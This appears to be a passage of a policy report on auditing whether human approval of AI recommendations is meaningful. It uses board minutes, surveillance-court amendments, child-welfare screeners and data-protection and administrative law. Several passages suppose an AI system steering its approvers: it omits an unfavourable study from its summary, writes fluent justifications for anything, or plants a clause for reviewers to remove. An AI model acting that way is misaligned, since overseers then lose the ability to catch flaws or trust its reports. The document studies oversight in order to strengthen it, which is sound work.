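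A board that starts publishing its discussions may look better prepared and more submissive, even if it is as willing to refuse a bad proposal as before.

Members may also settle their differences before the meeting starts. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who recalled that the chair visited each of the other governors in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that the committee negotiates embarrassing disagreements outside the room. Governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington as the chair, dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of those dissents came after 1993. The presidents of the regional reserve banks dissented 72 times over those 20 years. If a governor talks the chair out of a mistake in private, the transcript shows only agreement. But private talks probably don't explain the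 effects of publication, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked at the regional presidents alone.

### Company boards that rarely say no

Minutes are less detailed than transcripts, but far more bodies keep them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* studied the minutes of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Their summary gives the number of companies as eleven, while NBER's digest of the study, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*, gives it as nine, each with a year of minutes from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

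Boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took their own initiative on 8.1%. Management gave them only one option in 99% of cases, so they could seldom choose between alternatives unless they thought of one themselves.

The board looks much more active when the same minutes are counted by meeting. It did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. This figure is higher because each meeting covers several issues. A board that does something active on one issue in six, and discusses six issues per meeting, will do something active at about two-thirds of its meetings. A department could truthfully report either kind of figure about its own approvals, so an auditor should ask for both.

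Requests for information are better evidence of attention than silence, and they were more than twice as common as disagreement. But a member can ask a question out of habit or to appear diligent. An auditor can check whether the board waited for the answer before it voted, and whether the answer made any difference. Minutes may not show this, because whoever writes them can leave out a quarrel or tidy up a vague question. The boards were also supervising human managers, who could be embarrassed by a request they couldn't answer. An AI system will usually produce some answer immediately, so asking it takes little effort and may produce only an answer that no one has checked.

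### Amendments at the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may monitor people for intelligence purposes, and normally hears only from the government. In 2012 it received 1,789 applications involving electronic surveillance. According to the Justice Department's report to Congress, the government withdrew one and the court denied none. The judges modified the proposed orders in 40 cases, or about 2%, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

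Reggie Walton, then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in letters in 2013 that the annual figures covered only final applications. The government normally sends a draft first, and may revise or drop the application after the court's lawyers review the draft and raise problems. When the court counted these earlier changes between July and September 2013, it found that 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes as a result of its inquiries or actions.

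The two rates come from different periods and cover somewhat different sets of cases, but they probably differ mainly because changes are counted from different stages. An amendment rate that compares the final application with the signed order leaves out changes the court made earlier. For AI recommendations, the natural starting point is the first draft a human reviewer saw. If staff correct the system's draft before the minister sees it, the minister's own amendment rate may be zero while the department's is high.

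Walton's count is good evidence against the simplest version of the rubber-stamp charge, since the court often approved applications only after changes to them. It is weaker evidence that the court caught most flaws. The court did the counting itself, and outsiders could not see the changes. The total included changes to the information in an application as well as to the powers granted, and some of the changes to information may have improved the paperwork without affecting the surveillance.

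An amendment rate for AI drafts has to separate changes of substance from changes of wording, and officials' own changes from those the system suggested. Suppose officials alter 150 of 200 AI-drafted rules. They only improve the wording of 138 and change what the other 12 require. In 5 of those 12, the official accepted a revision that the system had offered. The amendment rate is 75% if every edit counts, 6% if only changes of substance count, and 3.5% if those changes must also come from the officials. Even the 3.5% includes any changes that made a sound rule worse.

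### Time spent

Time is easy to measure and can sometimes rule out careful reading. At 250 words a minute, a 30,000-word rule takes two hours to read. An official who signs it ten minutes after it arrives hasn't read it, although their staff may have. Transcripts allow a similar estimate for discussion. In the meetings that Hansen and colleagues studied, the FOMC's policy debates averaged about 7,850 words, which would take roughly 50 minutes to speak.

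A short meeting is much better evidence of neglect than a long one is of judgment. One person can do most of the talking in a long meeting. In one Israeli committee session that Shizgal and colleagues analysed, the chair spoke 60.5% of all the words. It is more useful to check whether the time spent varies with the difficulty of the proposal. If a board spends four minutes on each of 30 AI recommendations, whether it is correcting a typing error or removing a fire-safety rule, it is probably just keeping to the agenda. If it spends one minute on the typing error and an hour on the fire-safety rule, that shows at least that someone noticed the difference between them.

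### Reasons that changed the outcome

A body that knows auditors will read its records can stage a debate. One member raises an objection that everyone expects, another answers it, and the vote goes as planned. AI makes this easier, because a language model can write a polite and specific justification for approving almost anything, with counterarguments. Officials may also repeat a model's reasoning without intending to deceive anyone, as analysts in the farming trial often did when they justified their choices with the agent's arguments. Using a model to grade the reasons may not help. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while two models from other companies gave them 1.95.

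Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely to come from a body that exercises judgment than from a rubber stamp. Suppose well-written reasons accompany 95% of approvals by a body that exercises judgment and 90% of approvals by a rubber stamp. An auditor who finds such reasons in a file then learns almost nothing about which kind of body it is. Now suppose a body that exercises judgment changes the substance of one proposal in ten for a reason specific to that proposal, and a rubber stamp appears to do so for one in a thousand. A single such change multiplies the odds that the body exercises judgment by 100. These numbers are invented, but the contrast should hold whenever reasons are easy to produce and real changes are not.

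The absence of such changes is weaker evidence, especially when proposals are few or good. With the same numbers, 20 proposals without such a change would favour the rubber-stamp explanation by about 8 to 1. If the AI system's drafts were so good that a careful body would change only one in a hundred, the same 20 proposals would barely favour either explanation.

An auditor can test whether reasons are specific by removing the titles from ten proposals, shuffling the ten sets of reasons, and asking a reader to match each set to its proposal. A reason such as "The evidence did not cover buildings with one staircase" would fit only one proposal, while "The benefits outweigh the costs" would fit any of them. A model can also write reasons that pass this test, so the auditor must also check whether the reasons changed anything.

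Even then, a proposer who expects committee members to want a victory could include a clause just for them to remove. In the stairwell example, the record would have to show that the system's first draft covered single-staircase buildings, that the member's question came before the exemption, and that the question was not on a list of suggested questions the system supplied with the draft.

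## What approvers can see, ask and find out for themselves

The committee member who asked about buildings with one staircase had to know that such buildings exist and that a fire in one could trap people. If the AI system's report doesn't mention them, that knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose the system finds ten studies of stairwells, and its report omits the one that found dangerously slow evacuations. If nobody had carried out that study and the proposal were sound, the report would be the same, word for word. Members who know only what the report contains will therefore refuse the proposal equally often in both situations, however carefully they read. For this kind of flaw, the body is no better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones than Body C, which rejected recommendations at random.

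Asking the system helps only sometimes. If the system found the tenth study but left it out of the summary, a direct question about evacuation may bring it up. If the search missed the study, the answer will be that there is none. Members who know that fire services usually study evacuations may still notice the gap, but they would be using independent information.

An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she noticed that it "called out something completely different". The story is secondhand, but she could presumably tell that the summary was wrong because she knew the case, which suggests that approvers need similar knowledge to check an AI's output.

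### Four sources outside the system

| Source | Flaws it can expose | Flaws it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The raw evidence, such as studies and statutes | Misquotation and selective summaries | Studies that the system never found |
| A second analysis of the same data | Wrong calculations, and choices of method that drive the result | Errors in the data |
| Experts who did not prepare the proposal | Missing research and unrealistic assumptions | Assumptions common in their profession |
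| People whom the rule affects | Consequences in daily life | Effects on people who don't respond |

Raw evidence is only partly independent of the AI system if the system chose which documents to put in the file. Affected people can supply facts that no document contains. For example, tenants might report that their neighbours keep bicycles on the stairs, which halves the usable width.

Outside experts need access to an algorithm and some power over its use. In 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. An auditor who asked only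 whether Ofqual had consulted outsiders would have given Ofqual credit for that group.

The order in which approvers see these sources may matter too. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in a randomly assigned order. Whichever came first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary could not shift one formed from reviews. Judging a product is very different from deciding whether to change a fire rule, but a department can easily send members the fire service's letter before the AI summary.

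### The European watchdog's conditions and how to measure them

The EDPS paper on human oversight, from September 2025, describes the conditions people need in order to check a system. It starts by questioning twelve common assumptions. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems work together:

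- automation doesn't influence human judgment
- a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it
- the person has the authority to refuse
- people and machines do better together
- there is a workable way to override the system
- explanations improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a poor system

The other three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role.

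The paper mostly concerns decisions about individuals, and it makes recommendations rather than interpreting the law. Still, most of these assumptions are just as doubtful for policy advice. A system that works through thousands of rules may misunderstand one, write about it as fluently as the rest, and not refer it to a lawyer.

The recommendations cover time, competence, authority and working conditions. The time allowed should suit the task, since it takes longer to judge whether a photograph shows a driving offence than to confirm that it shows someone driving. Overseers need expertise in the field and training that includes examples of the system's failures. When there is no clear right answer, they also need criteria for a good decision. They must be able to override the system without fearing the consequences. In some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides,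 which may help explain why clerks changed so few profiles.

Working conditions include stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours and the targets that managers set. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments. Staff were responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

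An auditor can turn these conditions into things to count.

| Condition | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Information | Share of decisions where someone consulted a source outside the system; number of alternatives supplied |
| Time | Days between papers and vote; reviewers' hours per proposal |
| Competence | Share of reviewers with experience in the field and training on the system's known errors |
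| Authority | Share of requests answered before the vote; what happened after earlier objections |
| Working conditions | Proposals per reviewer per week; staff turnover; targets for volume |

These measures need careful definitions. Suppose a department approves 40 AI-recommended rules in a year, and 30 of the files name an outside source. In 12 of those, the source's letter arrived after the vote. In another 8, the source was a consultant who had read only the system's report. Only 10 of the 40 decisions then had independent information, which is 25% rather than 75%. Similarly, suppose members made 20 requests and got 18 answers in time, but 15 of the answers came from the system. People or outside sources then answered only 3 of the 20 requests in time, or 15%.

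The number of days between receiving the papers and voting also means little without knowing how much there was to read. The old RBA board had four days, which could be enough time to review one rule but far too little for 30. All these measures are better at ruling out judgment than at confirming it. A body that received no outside information could not have caught an omission, but one that received plenty may not have read it.

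### What child-welfare workers knew and what they felt free to do

Observation and interviews can show whether people use the information they have. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing 13 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suspected that workers there coped with the AI tool's faulty scores because they had information it lacked, and the observations support this.

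In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but staff decided to investigate because the caller had described worrying facts about a visiting relative, whom the tool could not take into account. Workers also discounted high scores that seemed to come from "retaliation reports", in which parents in a dispute repeatedly report each other.

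Yet some of these workers said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment. They knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings to discuss how often staff overrode the mandatory label. They felt there was a limit on overrides, though nobody had told them what it was. Workers who sent feedback about a score said they tended to be told why the score was right. By monitoring the override rate, the county may have lowered it. Any department that starts counting refusals also risks changing how often approvers refuse, whether up or down.

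The study covered only thirteen people in one office and didn't test how many overrides were correct. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Workers paid attention to extremely high or low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it.

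A father being in jail is a specific fact that the tool missed, but "it lacks context" is true of every score, so a worker could use it to justify any override. An auditor should therefore ask which fact was missing and how the worker learned it.

### Too many recommendations for too few people

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 students and researchers with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, and later said this was unachievable. They then proposed checking only a selection, such as answers with full marks or none, or those of students who would fail because of a harsh mark. Some suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. If officials chose the easiest cases, a department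 could truthfully report that they had checked 30% of its AI recommendations, even if those were the ones least likely to cause trouble.

Staff cuts make such choices more likely. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was untenable because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work with minimal privileges and report back to staff. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the customs agency, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

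Rojas's remark shows that a federal official responsible for AI security considers human review no longer feasible for his department. He was talking about AI tasks in general and gave no figures, so the remark doesn't show that anyone at the department approves policies without reading them. If his view is common, written promises of human oversight are weak evidence that the oversight happens.

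An auditor can test such promises with arithmetic. Three reviewers who each spend 10 hours a week on this work have 30 hours in total. If 60 recommendations arrive each week and comparing one with the statute takes 45 minutes, the reviewers can check at most 40, and at least a third go through unchecked. The department could slow the system down, hire more people or check a random sample. The EDPS warns that sampling often finds errors only after they have done harm, but a rule change usually takes months, so reviewers can sample recommendations before the change takes effect.

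### What approvers can report about themselves

Surveys are cheaper than observation. Approvers can probably answer factual questions about recent events fairly well, such as when the papers arrived, whether the papers included an alternative and whom they phoned. An auditor can check many of these answers against emails and calendars. Pressure from managers leaves fewer traces, so an anonymous survey may be the best evidence of it.

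People are much worse at judging how much AI influences them. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) predicted that they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks but used it for 47%. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part in experiments on writing about public issues. Those who used an AI assistant with biased suggestions moved towards its position, and most did not notice the bias or its effect on them. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so this evidence is closer to policy than the Amazon experiment. People in that experiment also often underestimated the summaries' influence. In the farming trial, only 15% of analysts mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

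Trust in an adviser is also a poor guide to the adviser's influence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations to charity were about the same whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

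Ministers may therefore rely on the system more or less than their stated views of it suggest. Asking them whether they exercised independent judgment is nearly useless. It is more useful to ask which documents they used that the system had not supplied, because somebody can check the answer.

### Checking one AI system with another

A department that is short of staff may ask a second AI system to check the first. This works badly if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often that happens. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

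*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two systems each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of false claims, so the second system catches 90% of the first one's errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 4.2%, and the second system catches 58%. At a correlation of 0.26, the second system catches 67%.

Gorbett and colleagues got those two correlations by reading models' verdicts from their internal activity and averaging across pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. In practice, mixing families helped even less than the example suggests, and the accuracy of the second system mattered more than who made it. Mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

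Different models probably share errors partly because they share training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text and refine their models in similar ways. These correlations probably overstate the problem, though, because even forecasters who work separately will err in the same direction when something unexpected happens.

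*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides stronger evidence of shared errors because it accounted for the difficulty of the questions. All nine models gave the wrong answer to 51 of 1,000 questions about the meaning of sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Rewording the prompts made little difference. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. If each system accepted only 2% of false claims but the correlation rose to 0.5, about 1% of false claims would get past both. Fewer errors would get through, but the second system would catch only about half of the false claims that the first accepted.

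The department can weaken the check further. If the second system receives only the first one's report, it can't detect an omission any better than a minister can. If the team that proposed the repeal also writes the second system's instructions, the team may tell it to check whether the reasoning is sound rather than look for what is missing. It would be better if the fire service wrote the instructions and the second system searched for evidence itself.

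Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A tester asks each system separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that the statute requires the stairwell rule and that it doesn't. A system that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a system that consistently misreads the statute will pass, so the check gives only a minimum number of errors.

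### When more information makes decisions worse

Allegheny County introduced its tool partly because workers already had too much information. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the records behind a call contain hundreds of data elements, which workers found hard to use systematically. The EDPS likewise advises against giving overseers excessive information, though it also warns against oversimplifying. A department that answers every request for evidence with a 2,000-page appendix would score well on access without helping its approvers understand the evidence.

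Independent information can also lead a body to reject good advice. Suppose an AI system makes 200 recommendations, of which 10 are flawed. The fire service objects to 8 of the flawed ones, but also to 38 of the 190 sound ones, because it worries about safety more than about rents. If the body rejected every recommendation the fire service objected to, only 8 of its 46 rejections (17%) would be justified.

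The objections still help reviewers decide where to look. If reviewers have 46 hours, they can spend about 14 minutes on each of the 200 recommendations or an hour on each of the 46 that drew an objection. The second plan gives them a chance to catch 8 of the 10 flawed proposals. They would need another source of information to find the other two, which drew no objection.

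## How laws and courts decide whether human involvement is real

Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide whether a person really made a decision, without knowing how that person would have treated a different recommendation. They look at indirect evidence, such as how often people followed the system's recommendations, what else they read and whether they could refuse. Many files contain only a recommendation and a signature, so who has to supply this evidence can matter more than the wording of the test.

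EU and UK data protection law, the EU's AI Act and a new Colorado law mainly concern decisions about individuals. General policies fall under older administrative law, such as the Tameside duty of inquiry in England and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in the US.

| Law | What it asks | Who has to show it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did software alone make the decision? | The organisation | In force since 2018 |
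| AI Act, Article 14 | Can people oversee the system effectively? | Mainly the system's provider | Applies from December 2027 for most companies |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Was there meaningful human involvement? | The organisation | In force since February 2026 |
| Colorado's law and rules | Did the output materially influence the decision? | The organisation, once a reviewer has seen the output | Due to start in January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
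| Tameside duty | Did the decision-maker make reasonable inquiries? | The challenger | In force since the 1970s |
| APA | Do the agency's reasons hold up? | The challenger | In force since 1946 |

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot escape the rule just by having an employee click "approve". The decision must be overseen by someone who has the authority and competence to change it and who considers all the relevant data.

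The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) then heard a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the human. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

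The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A department that buys an AI adviser could leave the public in the same position, because the vendor could say that ministers make the decisions even if they can't explain how the system reached its advice.

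Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that the bank's staff made no difference, since they followed the score almost every time. But as with the Dane County judge, many of those decisions might have been the same without the score. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed only seven decisions. The CJEU had no such estimate. It relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A bank that could show its staff assessed each applicant separately might therefore get a different result.

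The organisation would have to show that the human involvement is real. The GDPR's accountability principle requires whoever controls the processing of personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance with the law.

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the human reviewers in a case against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than a purely symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not established their qualifications and knowledge. In a parallel ruling, the court applied the same law to Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered it to explain its automated scoring of drivers,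 including scores for the likelihood of fraud.

The Amsterdam approach is more useful for testing a body that makes few decisions, because it doesn't depend on a long record of agreement. But it is also easier to satisfy on paper, since a company could document its reviewers' training and have them write a paragraph about each driver even if they were never ready to disagree with the software.

### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

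The AI Act became law in 2024, but its oversight duties for high-risk systems, originally due to start in August 2026, do not apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies now have until December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or who the human overseer should be.

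Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

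These duties concern what overseers can do, so a system could meet every design requirement, with a working override button and a clear warning about automation bias, and still be used by an official who approves everything. A regulator who found this would have to rely on the duties of the organisation using the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judges apply the law to the facts of a case and deciding who gets public benefits, but not recommending which housing regulations to repeal.

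### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK copied the GDPR into its own law when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). Ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

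Since 5 February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions by automation alone, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and to let those people comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A company that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved may now deny people these safeguards.

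The ICO has long advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Its guidance on AI adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. This is a sensible way to use an approval rate, because a high rate is treated as a reason to look closer and the organisation can still use other evidence to show that its reviews are genuine.

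### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies a similar idea when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending people. When the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. It must also keep records for three years that show it complied.

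An organisation avoids most of these duties if the system had no material influence, so it has a reason to say its staff decided for themselves. On 19 November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules that make this harder to claim. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume material influence if the system produces something like a score or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

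Suppose an employer rejects 100 applicants whose scores a recruiter has seen. The recruiter kept notes on interviews and work samples for 30 of them, but the other 70 files contain only a score and a rejection. If the attorney general had to prove that the score influenced each decision, those 70 files would help the employer because they contain nothing that would prove it. Under the presumption, the same files count against the employer. The presumption will be wrong about any of those 70 decisions that the recruiter thought hard about without writing anything down, but only the employer could have kept the notes.

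To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. It can also show that this person had enough time, expertise in the subject, and the authority to conduct their own review. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews candidates and reviews their work samples and scores. The presumption still applies, but evidence of this review can probably rebut it. An employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager hires the top candidate on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

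An earlier draft, from October, presumed influence when the output was "consistent with the outcome". Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy. The adopted wording that Staney quotes seems to avoid part of this problem, since the presumption applies once a reviewer sees the output, whether or not they agree with it. The careful reviewer still has to produce evidence, but Crenshaw's objection is much weaker because the presumption can be rebutted.

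More seriously, the evidence the rules accept doesn't measure influence very well. The analysts in the farming trial had the raw data and the final say, yet they mostly sided with the agent. An employer whose staff behaved like that might well rebut the presumption if it kept good records. Body C, which rejected recommendations at random, could also cite many decisions that went against the output.

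The law sets a stricter test for the human review that a rejected applicant can request. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". According to Staney, the rules also bar AI from assisting in this review, which the employer must complete within 45 days. This test comes closer than the others to requiring independent information, but it applies only after a rejected applicant requests a review.

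California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, set a lower standard for the original decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules treat a person as involved if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company with such a reviewer falls outside California's rules on automated decisions even if the output strongly influences the reviewer, but it could still be covered in Colorado.

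Nobody has yet tested Colorado's presumption in a dispute. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, and that a court had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the tool discriminated or the rejection was a mistake.

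### Why a general policy usually falls outside these laws

Colorado's law covers technology that processes personal data to help make a decision about an individual. The EU and UK rules on automated decisions likewise protect people whose data is processed. A tool such as HUD's, which compares regulations with statutes, doesn't process personal data or help make decisions about individuals. Repealing the stairwell rule could affect thousands of tenants, but none of them could use these laws to demand a human review of the repeal.

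Colorado also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review. The exemption makes sense for translation or formatting, but for policy advice it would leave out one of the main ways a system can steer an approver, which is omitting a study from the summary.

### Whether a minister asked enough questions

In England, courts can examine how a minister reached a policy decision. In the leading case, the education secretary ordered Tameside council in 1976 to go ahead with a plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the secretary. Lord Diplock said a court should consider whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

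Anyone who challenges the decision has to show that the minister failed to do this, which is hard because ministers mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable minister could have thought the inquiries sufficient. However, public bodies facing a challenge have a duty of candour, so they must explain honestly how they made the decision. A challenger may therefore learn what the minister saw, including whether a submission came from an AI system.

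Two later rulings bear more directly on AI advice. In a 2005 case about herbal remedies, the Court of Appeal ruled that a minister does not automatically know what officials know. Officials can summarise, but they have to pass on the facts that matter. By the same reasoning, a minister would not know about a fire study that the AI system found and left out of its report. In 2020 the same court ruled against South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked, itself or through independent verification, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. That ruling rests on a specific duty to consider equality, which also applies when public bodies make policy.

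None of this requires the minister to judge well. A minister who asked the fire service about evacuations, received an alarming answer and signed the repeal anyway would probably satisfy the Tameside duty.

### The duty to give reasons under the APA

When a US federal agency makes or repeals a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires it to publish a statement of the basis and purpose, normally after inviting comments. Courts can set aside an "arbitrary" or "capricious" rule. In State Farm, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its choice. The Reagan administration had repealed a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the seat belts would work. The court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags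 alone.

An AI system that recommended repealing the stairwell rule without considering an exemption for single-staircase buildings could cause the same kind of failure. If the fire service raised the point in its comments and the agency ignored it, a court could send the repeal back to the agency. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation, so a court could strike down the repeal if it rested on a misread statute. But courts will catch these mistakes only if someone with the right to sue does so and shows what was wrong.

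Courts applying the APA test an agency's published reasons, and who thought of them matters little. If an AI system wrote an accurate, well-supported explanation that responded to every important comment, courts could uphold the repeal even if nobody at the agency had read the explanation. If an official had an excellent reason for the repeal but signed a notice that contained only the system's bad ones, the agency would probably lose, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

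Challengers who suspect that the secretary merely signed face another obstacle, because courts rarely examine how an official reached a decision. In 1936, in a dispute over livestock fees, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. When the dispute came back in 1941, the court said that the secretary of agriculture should not have been made to testify about how much of the record he had studied. Judges still avoid such questions unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. They made an exception in 2019, when they blocked a citizenship question on the census because the evidence showed that the commerce secretary's stated reason was contrived. A secretary who signs an AI-drafted repeal without reading it, and gives no other sign of bad faith, will probably never have to explain that in court.

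### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many human oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

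Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Green would then let the public review and approve that justification. Colorado and the ICO mostly ask for evidence that a reviewer had the time, information and authority to disagree, while Green wants evidence that reviewers improve the decisions.

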